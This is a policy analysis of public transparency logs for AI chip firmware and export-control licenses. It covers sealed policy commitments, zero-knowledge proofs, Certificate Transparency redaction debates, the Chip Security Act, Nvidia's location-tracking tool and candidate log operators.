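Certificate logs mainly help people assign blame. Treitz treats this as the central purpose of Certificate Transparency and defines it strictly. When something goes wrong, the evidence must identify everyone who caused it and nobody who is innocent. The paper found that the basic system can do this only if the log follows the protocol.

The prospect of blame deters misconduct when someone can punish it. Symantec was a large certificate authority, but it depended on browsers to accept its certificates. Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting those certificates in 2018, after further violations came to light. An AI chip maker with few competitors has less to fear from its customers, and a regulator may have even less to fear.

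It may also be hard to prove who is responsible. If version 14 contains a back door, the log shows that someone used Example Chips' key, but the company can say that someone stole the key or that an employee acted alone. A record of who approved each release, kept by someone outside the company, would make those claims easier to check.

A log entry prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts before the update takes effect, and a waiting period gives them time to do so. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks on software packages and calculated that a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases. This works because so many people use these packages that somebody usually discovers the malware quickly. Waiting would have helped less reliably in the certificate cases. With a 14-day wait, Google would have had ten days left to act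 on Symantec's certificate after announcing it, but Fina's first certificate would have taken effect about 18 months before the first public report.

Automatic rules don't need a reader, but they can block useful updates. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has offered a rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that it blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. No tested variant of the rule could distinguish a recent fix of this kind from an attack. On an AI chip, such a rule could leave a known flaw unfixed until the maker corrected the evidence of the update's origin.

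Preventing a bad update, rather than detecting it afterwards, matters more when its effects can't be reversed. If a regulator wrongly gives a company six-day licenses instead of three-month ones, the company can point to the log entries, complain and get longer licenses, and its main loss is time. If firmware leaks the weights of a trained AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), proving guilt later won't get them back. Chips could therefore accept licenses as soon as they are logged but wait for outside review before running new firmware.

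## How much of an export-sensitive policy can stay secret while its existence is public?

Monitors can object only to what they can read, and a chip maker or regulator may have good reasons to hide parts of an update. This table lists six things they might hide, with rough estimates of how long each would need to stay secret.

| Secret | Reason to hide it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for an unpatched flaw | Attackers can find the flaw by studying the fix | Days or weeks, until most chips have the fix |
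| Fleet size | Competitors could infer a company's plans | A year or two for a company, perhaps always for a military |
| Customer names | Buyers may not want rivals or governments to know what they bought | Years |
| Chip locations | Thieves and enemy planners could use them | Years, or as long as the chips stay there |
| Detection threshold | Evaders would stay just below it | Years, or as long as the regulator uses it |
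| Test data | Developers could train a model to pass the test | Always, unless the regulator retires the test |

Dalrymple asked for policies to be disclosed openly, except for confidential test data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues study how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They recommend building the checking system in the open, but think major states should also have private tests that they never share.

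The simplest way to protect a secret is to leave it out of the update. If a regulator uses a threshold only to choose which data centers to inspect, the threshold can stay in the regulator's files. Secrets that the chip needs are harder to protect.

### What American export law protects

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover AI chips and the "technology" behind them, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use them. The separate rules for weapons call this "technical data." Chip designs and some firmware source code could qualify as technology. A limit on how many chips may work on one job probably wouldn't, since nobody needs that number to build a chip.

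These rules generally don't cover unclassified technology that its owner publishes without restrictions, so a maker could usually put its own source code in a public log. But showing unpublished, controlled source code to a foreign engineer can count as an export, even if the engineer is in the United States. A maker might therefore need an export license to show a foreign inspector code that it could publish without one.

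The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold license applications, and its decisions on them, from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. An application names the buyer and the number of chips. This requirement applies to the government, so a company could still publicize its own application.

It is unclear whether a license that activates a single chip would get the same protection. If it did, an American regulator probably couldn't log customers' names, and its lawyers would have to decide whether blinded chip IDs were acceptable.

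### Committing to a hidden policy

Suppose Example Regulator writes its policies from a public template with two blanks. One is the maximum number of chips allowed on a job, which has 100 possible values, and the other is the maximum time the job may run, which has 20, so there are 2,000 possible policies. If the log contains only the policy's hash, anyone with a laptop could hash all 2,000 versions and find the match in well under a second.

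A commitment prevents this. The regulator picks a random 256-bit number r, joins it to the policy P, and logs

C = H(P ‖ r).

A guesser would now have to try up to 2,000 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations, which is far too many to try. To open the commitment, the regulator publishes P and r, and anyone can recompute the hash. The regulator can't substitute another policy, because it would have to find a different P and r with the same hash.

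Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) used this construction in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, in a system for secret court orders. For national security, they recommend considering a stronger kind of commitment, such as the Pedersen commitment, which would hide the text even from someone with unlimited computing power. But a large quantum computer could let the author of a Pedersen commitment open it to a different text. The hash is probably the better choice for a chip log, where the author may be dishonest.

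The update package must include P and r so that the chip can check the policy against the log. If the package isn't encrypted, every K7 owner can read the policy, and one of them will probably leak it. The regulator could encrypt the package so that only the chip can decrypt it, but owners would then be obeying rules they couldn't see. Keeping test data secret may justify that, but keeping customer names and fleet sizes secret doesn't, because each owner already knows its own.

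### Opening the policy later

If part of a policy needs to stay secret only for a limited time, its log entry can contain a commitment to the contents and a date by which the issuer must publish them. Apple already allows itself up to 90 days to publish its server software.

Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for treaties. A state could commit to a list of its sensitive sites, then reveal parts of it over time or when another state challenges it. The delay could start long and shrink as trust grows. They warn that a state could lie in the hidden list and not be caught until much later. They recommend opening some parts of the list early, chosen at random or by a rival.

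Random checks often miss rare abuses. Suppose a log has 1,000 sealed entries and inspectors open 50 of them. If ten are improper, the inspectors have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is improper, the chance is 5 percent. An owner who suspects a particular entry should therefore be able to demand that it be opened.

The issuer may also never open the entry. Frankle and colleagues report that many temporarily sealed surveillance orders in American courts stay secret indefinitely because the courts forget about them. A chip log could refuse new sealed entries from any issuer with an overdue one. In case an issuer claims to have lost r, the log could require an encrypted copy of P and r, with the decryption key divided among seven trustees so that any four could recover it. But any four could also open the entry early, and they might not discover that the copy was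 fake until they tried to decrypt it.

Even if the opening happens on time, the policy may have done its harm months earlier.

### Letting inspectors read it now

Inspectors could read a policy that isn't safe to publish. The issuer would give each of them P and r, and they would recompute the commitment and compare it with the logged one. Since the chips make the same comparison, the issuer couldn't show inspectors a harmless text and send the chips a different one. The inspectors would then sign a public statement, such as "This policy names no customer", and chips could refuse a sealed policy without enough of these signatures.

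If the inspectors are officials with security clearances, outsiders have to trust the government that wrote the policy. Clearance also doesn't guarantee effective oversight. According to Frankle and colleagues, the secret court that oversees American national security surveillance has complained that it can't independently check whether agencies obey its orders.

Inspectors from a rival state would have a stronger motive to object, but they would also learn the secret. Harack and colleagues describe a similar standoff over AI tests. If the testing state reveals its test code, the other side can prepare a model that passes, but if it hides the code, the other side can't be sure that the test won't steal its algorithms. They propose running such tests in a data center that both sides have checked. For a chip policy, each inspector's program could read P there and report only "pass" or "fail",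 though both states would first have to agree on the hardware.

### Publishing the rule but hiding the number

A policy could also be mostly public, as in this invented entry:

```
ILLUSTRATION: PARTLY SEALED POLICY
issuer       Example Regulator
scope        all K7 chips
rule         stop any job that uses more than N chips
range        N is between 10,000 and 50,000
sealed       H(N ‖ r) = 71d0...c4e9
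start        July 1, 2027
end          September 30, 2027
opens        October 1, 2027
```

Monitors can see what kind of rule it is, whom it covers and how strict it could be. But an owner with enough chips can find the hidden limit, N, by testing. It tries a job with 30,000 chips and, if the job runs, tries 40,000, halving the range each time. Sixteen tests are enough to find N among the 40,001 possible values. Hiding a limit that chips enforce therefore works mainly against people who don't have many chips.

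A regulator can also use the hidden number to target one company. If only one company runs jobs on more than 30,000 chips, setting N to 30,000 restricts that company alone, even though the stated scope is accurate. Hidden test data gives the regulator even more freedom, because it could choose a test that only one company's model would fail.

### Proving that a hidden policy obeys a public rule

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can show that a statement is true without revealing why. For a sealed policy with commitment C, the regulator would prove this statement:

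"I know a P and an r such that H(P ‖ r) = C, and P passes the public test T."

T is a short program that anyone can read. To enforce the rule "names no single chip", T would check that no condition in P refers to a chip ID, a customer or an address. If P passes, the regulator can always produce a proof of that, but even a dishonest regulator can't feasibly produce one if P fails. Readers learn nothing about P from the proof except that it passes.

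This works only if P is a simple form with fixed fields. If P could contain arbitrary code, no test could always determine whether the code treats one chip differently. Even with fixed fields, a policy can satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. For example, "Stop jobs that use exactly 24,576 chips" names no chip, but it may affect only one data center.

#### The system for secret court orders

It is unclear whether anyone has built such a proof for chip policies. The closest working example is the prototype that Frankle and colleagues designed for American surveillance orders, which courts often seal so that suspects don't find out. Each party posts to a public append-only ledger:

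1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police or another agency asks a technology company for the data. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company hands over the data and posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered.

If naming the order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders. The researchers tested the proofs on messages of up to 1,232 bytes, using a computer with 16 processor cores:

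| What the proof shows | Size of the key for checking it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The poster can open this commitment | 10.6 kilobytes | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments hide the same text | 20.8 kilobytes | A few milliseconds |
| One commitment hides the same text as one of 100 others | 1 megabyte | 40 milliseconds |
| One commitment hides the same text as one of 1,000 others | 10.2 megabytes | 338 milliseconds |

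Each proof was only 287 bytes, but creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes and required a separate key of up to hundreds of megabytes. That much time and storage would be acceptable for a policy that lasts three months. A longer policy would need more of both, and a test such as "names no single chip" would add work that the prototype didn't measure.

The proofs also require a setup step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one institution is honest and destroys its share. For a chip log, the participants should include rival states.

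The system also produces public statistics through multiparty computation, which calculates a result from several parties' private numbers without revealing them. Each judge splits a count into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. No single court learns the count, but together they can compute the national total. In simulations, this took under 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, compared with nearly eight minutes for 300 judges computing it directly among themselves. Answering questions such as "How many judges issued more than ten orders?" took tens of minutes for large groups. The simulations ran all the parties on one computer, so a real network would probably be slower.

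Chip owners could use the same method to publish the total number of chips in use without revealing any company's fleet. Monitors could compare that total with the number of licensed chips, although an owner could still lie about its own count.

If an agency and a company secretly agreed to post nothing, the court system's ledger would contain no trace of the surveillance. The researchers rely on judges to check for the missing records if the data later becomes evidence. A chip log could close this gap without a trial if chips rejected unlogged updates. But the court prototype also assumes that judges follow the procedure honestly, and a chip log has to work even if the regulator doesn't.

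*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) covers the case where the rule itself is secret. In its design, an agency commits to both its records and the rules, then proves that the records obey the rules without revealing either. A regulator could use this to show that it had applied the same secret threshold to every license applicant, but not that the threshold was fair.

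### Could the sealed entry be the targeted update?

The main objection to sealed entries is that one of them could be the kind of update the log is supposed to expose. Suppose a sealed policy makes a chip stop working if it belongs to Customer 12. The policy has a valid signature, an inclusion proof and six cosignatures, but outsiders can see only that it exists, not what it does.

The best reply is to limit what the chip accepts from the sealed part. In the partly sealed policy above, the K7 would read the scope and the rule from the public text and take only N from the sealed part. It would check that N matches the commitment and lies between 10,000 and 50,000, and reject the policy otherwise. A single number can't contain an instruction about Customer 12. The chip makes these checks itself, so a zero-knowledge proof is needed only to convince people who don't trust the chip's code.

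The regulator also couldn't send different values of N to different customers under the same entry, because the commitment fixes one value. To use two values, it would have to log two entries for the same model and dates, which monitors could see and the log's rules could forbid.

A regulator could still choose an N that hurts only one company. The rules could reduce this risk by allowing only five round values, such as 10,000 and 20,000, which would exclude a value like 40,001. The random r would keep the choice secret even from someone who knew all five. However, one of the allowed values might still happen to hurt only the company the regulator wanted to target.

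This reply fails for firmware, because firmware is code and could do almost anything. A sealed security fix might contain a back door for one customer's chips. The least bad compromise may be to seal the fix for a week at most and require reviewers from two rival countries to examine it first. Owners who don't need the fix urgently could wait until the seal expires.

In the secret-extension case, sealing the text wouldn't save the cheater if the signatures stayed public.

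### Hiding which chip an entry is about

The blinded chip ID in the sample license entry is itself a commitment, and it has two flaws. It exposes a chip's whole history when the owner protests a refusal. A dishonest regulator could also use a different random number for the same chip and log a license under a label the owner wouldn't recognize.

A verifiable random function (VRF) can fix both. The regulator has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The secret key turns each input into a label that looks random and produces a proof that the label is correct. Each input has only one valid label. Without the secret key or the proof, nobody can work out which input a label came from, even by guessing inputs.

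CONIKS, a design for public directories of encryption keys for private messaging, works this way. The directory files Alice's key under the label for her name. Anyone who looks up Alice gets her key and the proof, so the server can't keep a second key for her under another label. Users who download the whole directory can't extract a list of its users. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) cites CONIKS as one of at least two systems that combine transparency with privacy in this way.

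For a chip license, the input could be the chip's ID and the current quarter. The chip would check the proof and reject a license filed under any other label, so the owner would know where to look for unexpected licenses. To protest a refusal, the owner would reveal only that quarter's proof. However, monitors could no longer follow a chip from one quarter to the next, so they would miss a suspicious jump in its license ID unless the owner reported it. If the regulator's secret key leaked, anyone with a list of chip IDs could identify every old entry.

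### What timing, size and number still reveal

Even when a log entry's contents are secret, its existence and timing can reveal information. Frankle and colleagues point out that in an area with little crime, a criminal group could change its behavior just from learning that a judge had approved some surveillance. Likewise, if a sealed firmware fix appeared two days after a conference talk about K7 memory, attackers would know where to look for a flaw.

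An entry's size can also reveal something about its contents. If sealed policies are usually 2 kilobytes long and one is 50, it probably contains a list. Padding every policy to the same length would prevent this comparison.

To hide the timing, the regulator could publish a sealed entry on a fixed schedule, using a dummy when it had nothing to issue. A weekly schedule would be too slow for emergencies. At Dalrymple's pace of one entry every ten minutes, nearly all the entries would be dummies, but at 4 kilobytes each they would take up only about 215 megabytes a year.

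However, dummy entries make abuse harder to detect because monitors can't tell how many real secret policies exist. The regulator would therefore have to open every dummy on schedule too, so that it couldn't pass off an embarrassing policy as a blank one.

Frankle and colleagues also suggest that judges could sign as anonymous members of a group, to hide who approved an order. A chip log shouldn't copy that, because it relies on visible signatures to expose secret extensions.

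### The dispute over redacted website names

Certificate authorities and browser makers argued for years about whether public logs could hide part of an entry. Certificate logs publish every website name they receive, including names such as "secret.example.com" that a company may use only internally. In 2016, Symantec would soon have to log all its certificates, and some of its customers wanted to keep such names private.

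Engineers had trouble agreeing on a method. Messeri's IETF slides, *trans*, list several attempts. The first replaced the hidden words with question marks. The next used plain hashes, but the words were easy to guess because website names tend to be short and predictable. Later versions added a random value, but one put it in the logged version of the certificate, where anyone trying to guess the words could read it. Messeri reported that certificate authorities and browser makers were both unhappy.

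A commitment solves the guessing problem. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* describes a design in which the log shows "example.com" and a commitment to the rest of the name. The certificate contains the hidden part and the random value used in the commitment, so a visitor's browser can check them. A monitor working for the company can only count the hidden names, so it can detect a problem if the company has 12 private names and the log shows 13.

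The policy questions were harder. In *Policy Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) wrote for Chrome that unlimited redaction was unacceptable because monitors would learn nothing from an entry for "*.?.com". One compromise would have allowed "?.secret.example.com" but not "?.example.com", which might refer to the company's main website. Symantec replied that most of its customers who had opted out of logging used the shorter form and would have to rename their internal sites.

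Nobody found a good answer for website owners who saw a redacted certificate they hadn't requested. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* explains that if the person who requested the certificate can veto its disclosure, an attacker can use that veto against the real owner, but without a veto, an attacker may be able to uncover a legitimate secret. Sleevi (2016), in *Recourse for domain owners who discover unknown certificates issued to their domain*, worried that a certificate authority might cite its privacy policy as a reason not to revoke a redacted certificate.

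On May 24, 2016, Chrome decided that redacted entries wouldn't count as disclosure. *Name Redaction* (Sleevi, 2016) left open whether Chrome might reconsider if someone solved the problems with redaction. Symantec put its redacted entries in a separate log that Chrome didn't trust. A draft standard for redaction by Stradling and Messeri expired in July 2017.

Entrust, Secom, Comodo and other authorities tried again that November, in an email thread titled *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (2017). They said that makers of internet-connected devices wanted to hide device numbers, locations and how many units they had shipped. Mozilla notes that redaction wouldn't have hidden the number of units shipped, because it doesn't change the number of entries. Eric Mill, an adviser at the U.S. General Services Administration, replied that neither his agency nor the Defense Department was asking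 for redaction for a new set of public certificates. He expected companies to hide far more than they needed to. Even the Defense Department could manage without redaction, though website names are less sensitive than military chip locations.

Browsers have since become stricter. Until June 1, 2026, DigiCert let customers keep a certificate out of the logs entirely. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* says some used this option to hide internal addresses or the names of unreleased products. Companies that still want secrecy can use private certificates, which only computers they have configured will trust.

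Chip owners couldn't use a policy outside the public log, because their chips would reject it. An owner whose chips obey a sealed policy should therefore have a right that website owners never got, to have an independent inspector read the policy within days. Neither the regulator nor any other customer should be able to veto the request.

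## Who would run a log for AI chips, and would makers, buyers and governments accept it?

Congress is close to requiring security features on exported AI chips, but not a public record of what those features do. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for such a record. Dalrymple wants authorities to make chip policies public, and Bryan Ford proposed independent witnesses for software updates in 2016. Neither worked out who would run a log for AI chips, who would pay for it or who could refuse an entry.

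### What Congress may soon require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would help American officials find chips smuggled to China and other restricted countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, using techniques feasible at enactment.

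The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possibilities: inspections of data centers, statements from the companies that own the chips, and a signal that reveals a GPU's location when it comes online. Rehman, a blogger with no legal experience, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knew the date could move smuggled chips out beforehand.

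These provisions wouldn't require anyone to publish the firmware that does the checking, or to record changes to it. Commerce could perhaps add such a requirement when it writes the detailed rules. Requiring chips to reject unlogged updates would be harder, at least at first, because no AI chip is known to do this and the bill refers to techniques that are already feasible.

The bill's chances improved on December 3, 2026, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that he had not signaled support for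 them before. The final text was still to come on December 4, so the wording may differ from the March version.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could implement chip tracking. The magazine published his account on November 12. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

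Foster is promoting the bill, and no document confirms his account. But 18 days later Nvidia announced a location requirement of its own, which makes his account more believable.

Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, with the license checked before the chip could connect. Reuters reported that his original plan already included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. A log would matter more under the 2027 bill than under the Chip Security Act, because a licensing system lets somebody switch chips off, while a location check only produces a report.

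### What Nvidia's tracking software reports

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

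Fleet Intelligence estimates location from data that the servers send and from how long their messages take, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Timing can limit where a GPU is because light travels only about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a GPU answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometers, so the GPU is within 500 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the GPU might be far away or the network might be busy.

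Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country, but not a building. It is also unclear whether the GPU itself signs each timed message. If an ordinary computer could answer instead, one in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen.

Outsiders can inspect at least part of Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is free and open source, and that it also monitors the GPUs' health and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. But Nvidia describes it as a managed service, so some of the work presumably happens on Nvidia's servers. It is unclear whether the published code includes that part, or whether a customer who rebuilds the program would get the same file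 that Nvidia distributes.

A log could record every release of Fleet Intelligence, which would let a cloud company in Malaysia check that it had the same version as one in Brazil. The log's rules would have to cover the tool explicitly, because it isn't chip firmware. Even then, the log couldn't show what Nvidia or the American government did with the data.

Fleet Intelligence can do little about smuggled chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on the day of Scott's decision, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Huang added in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone. Someone who buys a smuggled computer can choose not to install Fleet Intelligence. Officials might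 notice that a chip had stopped reporting, but they wouldn't learn where it had gone.

### What could a log have shown in the H20 dispute?

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed to meet American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors and no kill switches, which are hidden controls for shutting them down.

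Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also denied putting active tracking hardware on its GPUs, though it has admitted that it can estimate a GPU's location from message delays. Both can be true, since the delays reveal something about location even if the chip has no tracking feature. China doesn't appear to have published technical evidence for its suspicions, and outsiders had no good way to check Nvidia's denial.

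Suppose Nvidia had been logging all its firmware since the H20 first went on sale, and the chips had refused anything unlogged. The log would have helped with some of China's possible suspicions more than others:

| Suspicion | What the log could have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| The H20's normal firmware has a back door | Every image Nvidia had released, so that Chinese engineers could examine them if Nvidia also published the files | A back door that looked like an ordinary bug |
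| Chips sold to China got special firmware | Two hashes for one version, or an entry with an unusually narrow scope | A list of chip IDs hidden inside an image that everyone received |
| Nvidia could send a shutdown order later | Any new firmware containing the order, before a chip could run it | A command that worked through the chip's circuits or through firmware already installed |
| The chips reveal where they are | Changes to firmware that collects or sends location data | Estimates from the delay of ordinary messages |

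The most serious gap is that a log would not reveal a kill switch built into the chip's circuits. A particular sequence of data could trigger the switch without any update, so nothing new would appear in the log. China would have to look for the switch by examining the chip's design or taking the chip apart, and either method might miss a small circuit hidden among billions of transistors.

The log would also have to exist before the dispute. If Nvidia had started one in August 2025, it could have added its old H20 firmware but couldn't have proved the list was complete. A new release could have made the chips reject any old secret image by raising their rollback counters past every earlier version, but Chinese owners would have had to install that update from the company they suspected.

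This was in one respect an easy case for a log, because Chinese owners would have been checking their own chips for their own protection, much as developers do with Go's checksum database. They would have had no reason to block the chips' responses, so even a remote check might have worked. They would still have had to trust Nvidia's attestation hardware, but they could have replaced a general accusation with a specific list of files.

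### Who could run the log?

If a log has enough independent witnesses, its operator can't easily show different histories to different people. But the operator can still refuse an entry, publish it late or shut the log down. The choice of operator therefore matters most to people who need something logged against the operator's wishes, such as an owner whose license request the regulator would rather ignore.

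The cost of running a log shouldn't decide the matter. Staff would cost far more than hardware, and a team of five, enough to have somebody on call at all hours, might cost up to $2 million a year in the United States. According to Faisal, Nvidia made $2.4 billion last quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China, which is more than $1 million an hour.

| Operator | Cost | Incentive to misbehave | Exposure to secret legal orders |
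|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Lowest, because it already runs servers for signed files | Strong. It could hide its own mistakes or a deal with one customer | High. One order could cover both the signing key and the log |
| Industry body | Low, and members could share it | Moderate. The companies it records would pay its bills | High if it is in the maker's country, though it would need a separate order |
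| Standards institute | Low, but it may need to hire operators | Weak. It sells no chips, but a government may control its budget | Depends on its country and its legal independence |
| Regulator | Low compared with the cost of issuing licenses | Strong. It would be recording its own policies and refusals | Highest. It may be part of the government that writes the order |
| International body | Highest, including years of negotiation | Moderate. Members could trade favors or block decisions | Lower if a treaty protects it from its host country's courts |
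| Several logs | A few times the cost of one | Weak if the operators have different interests | Low if the logs are in countries that don't cooperate |

A log would be quickest to set up if the chip maker ran it. Google and Apple already run logs for their own products. Nvidia's service for publishing reference values already handles signed files for each firmware release, so adding a log to it would be a modest job.

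An industry body could run one log for all makers, so that buyers would not have to follow a different log for each. The Open Compute Project already publishes short security reviews for products from many companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association would be a worse choice, because part of its job is to argue against rules its members dislike.

NIST is the obvious American standards institute to run a log, and it has long experience with cryptography. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also contains the bureau that enforces export controls. A foreign buyer might reasonably see little difference between a log run by NIST and one run by the regulator. An institute in Switzerland or Singapore would be more independent of Washington, though an American regulator might not want to depend on it to deliver an emergency restriction.

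An international body would suit a treaty between rival states, such as the agreements that Aarne and Petrie have in mind for flexHEGs. It would make less sense for American export controls, which China opposes and would be unlikely to help administer.

#### Using several logs

Chips could require proof that an update is in at least m of n logs. A signer could then hide an update from the public only with help from the operators of m logs and enough of those logs' witnesses. The operators of n − m + 1 logs would have to refuse an update to block it. If chips required two logs out of three, hiding or blocking an update would take two logs, so one bad operator could not do either alone.

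Monitors would have to read all three logs. Suppose a regulator put a secret policy in logs A and C, and a monitor read only A and B. If A's operator was dishonest, it could show the monitor a version of A without the policy, and the monitor would find nothing in B either. Each extra log would also add proofs and signatures to every update package, and designers would have to avoid the flaw in Sigstore's library that let one log count as several.

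Dividing the entries by type may be best. Each maker could run a log for its own firmware, because a maker that refused to log a release would mainly be blocking its own product. Policies, licenses and license requests should go into at least two logs outside the regulator's control, because an operator that refused to log one of these could shut down someone else's chips.

### Would buyers want it?

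A buyer outside the United States has the most to gain. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia owns 10,000 K7s, the imaginary chips from the earlier examples. If the K7s accept only logged updates, the company can see whether its chips are subject to a harsher policy than those in Texas. It could show this evidence to its customers, its government or a court.

Buyers may not insist on such evidence if accepting controls gets them chips sooner. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with an office in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the rules were "vilifying an entire region" and slowing sales to honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence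 if promising to do so helped those customers get approval.

A small cloud company with few alternatives will probably accept whatever Nvidia requires. Larger buyers could bargain for a log in their purchase contracts if another maker had comparable chips. They would also want limits on what the log revealed about their fleets.

One of the bills attached to the defense act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A log couldn't reassure Chinese buyers about chips they weren't allowed to buy, but it might still matter for chips already in China.

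### Would makers accept it?

A log would help makers defend themselves against accusations like China's. Nvidia could offer a customer evidence that every H20 ran the same published firmware, which would be more convincing than a denial. If somebody stole a signing key and used it to sign an unlogged image, the maker could also argue that the image wasn't an official release because it had no log entry.

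But a log would create evidence against makers too. Suppose Example Chips, the K7's maker, logs version 14 on March 1, learns of a serious flaw in April and logs the fix on July 1. A customer whose data leaked in June could use the logged dates in a lawsuit. Makers already face this risk when they announce fixes, but a log would also reveal fixes they would prefer to release quietly. If the log broke down and delayed an urgent fix, customers might blame the maker for relying on it.

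Trade secrets are less of a problem if the log holds only hashes than if it must show outsiders what the firmware does. Makers would have reason to log as little as possible, so a regulator or large customer would have to push for more.

Nvidia's recent behavior suggests it can change its position quickly under pressure. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the November announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia made the announcement the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress about how its most advanced chips had reached China. At the Senate hearing, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight one of his earlier bills. Huang now says the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

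The industry's claim that the technology isn't ready is weaker for location checks than for other controls. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology to track chips already existed, and Fleet Intelligence is in large-scale use. But in 2024 CNAS expected controls that must withstand a dishonest owner to need up to four more years of work, and Google's firmware that refuses to run without a log entry is only a demonstration. Makers would have good reason to ask for a trial on one chip model before any general requirement.

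### Would governments accept it?

The US government might want to update chips without warning their users. Suppose officials learn that 5,000 smuggled K7s are training a model for a foreign military. They could ask the maker for special firmware that reports who is using the chips, then wait a few weeks before shutting them down. If the K7s accepted only logged updates, a new log entry could alert the users before the firmware was installed. Sealing the entry would hide its contents, but an unscheduled sealed entry might still alert them.

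Congress could allow unlogged updates for national security, but the exception would remove most of the log's value to foreign buyers. A missing entry would no longer prove wrongdoing, because the exception might cover the update. The chips would also need a mechanism for accepting unlogged updates, and a thief or corrupt official could try to exploit it. To reassure foreign buyers with the log, a government would have to give up covert updates and rely on inspections, ordinary investigations and refusing to renew licenses.

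The American government would benefit from a log too. Lawmakers want other countries to build their AI systems on American chips, but also want to control where those chips go. Foreign customers have less reason to buy non-American chips if they can check that the controls do only what the government has announced. A log would also help Congress and the courts find out whether the regulator was treating companies equally.

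A log probably wouldn't satisfy China's government. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its objections to adding the three export measures to the defense bill. It objected to the restrictions themselves, and publishing every policy wouldn't loosen them. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it has some interest in keeping people suspicious of American ones.

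Governments of countries that legally import American chips have more to bargain over. Malaysia, for example, wants data centers, and the United States wants help keeping those data centers from passing chips on to China. Malaysia could agree to location checks and inspections on the condition that an institution it chooses runs one of the logs.
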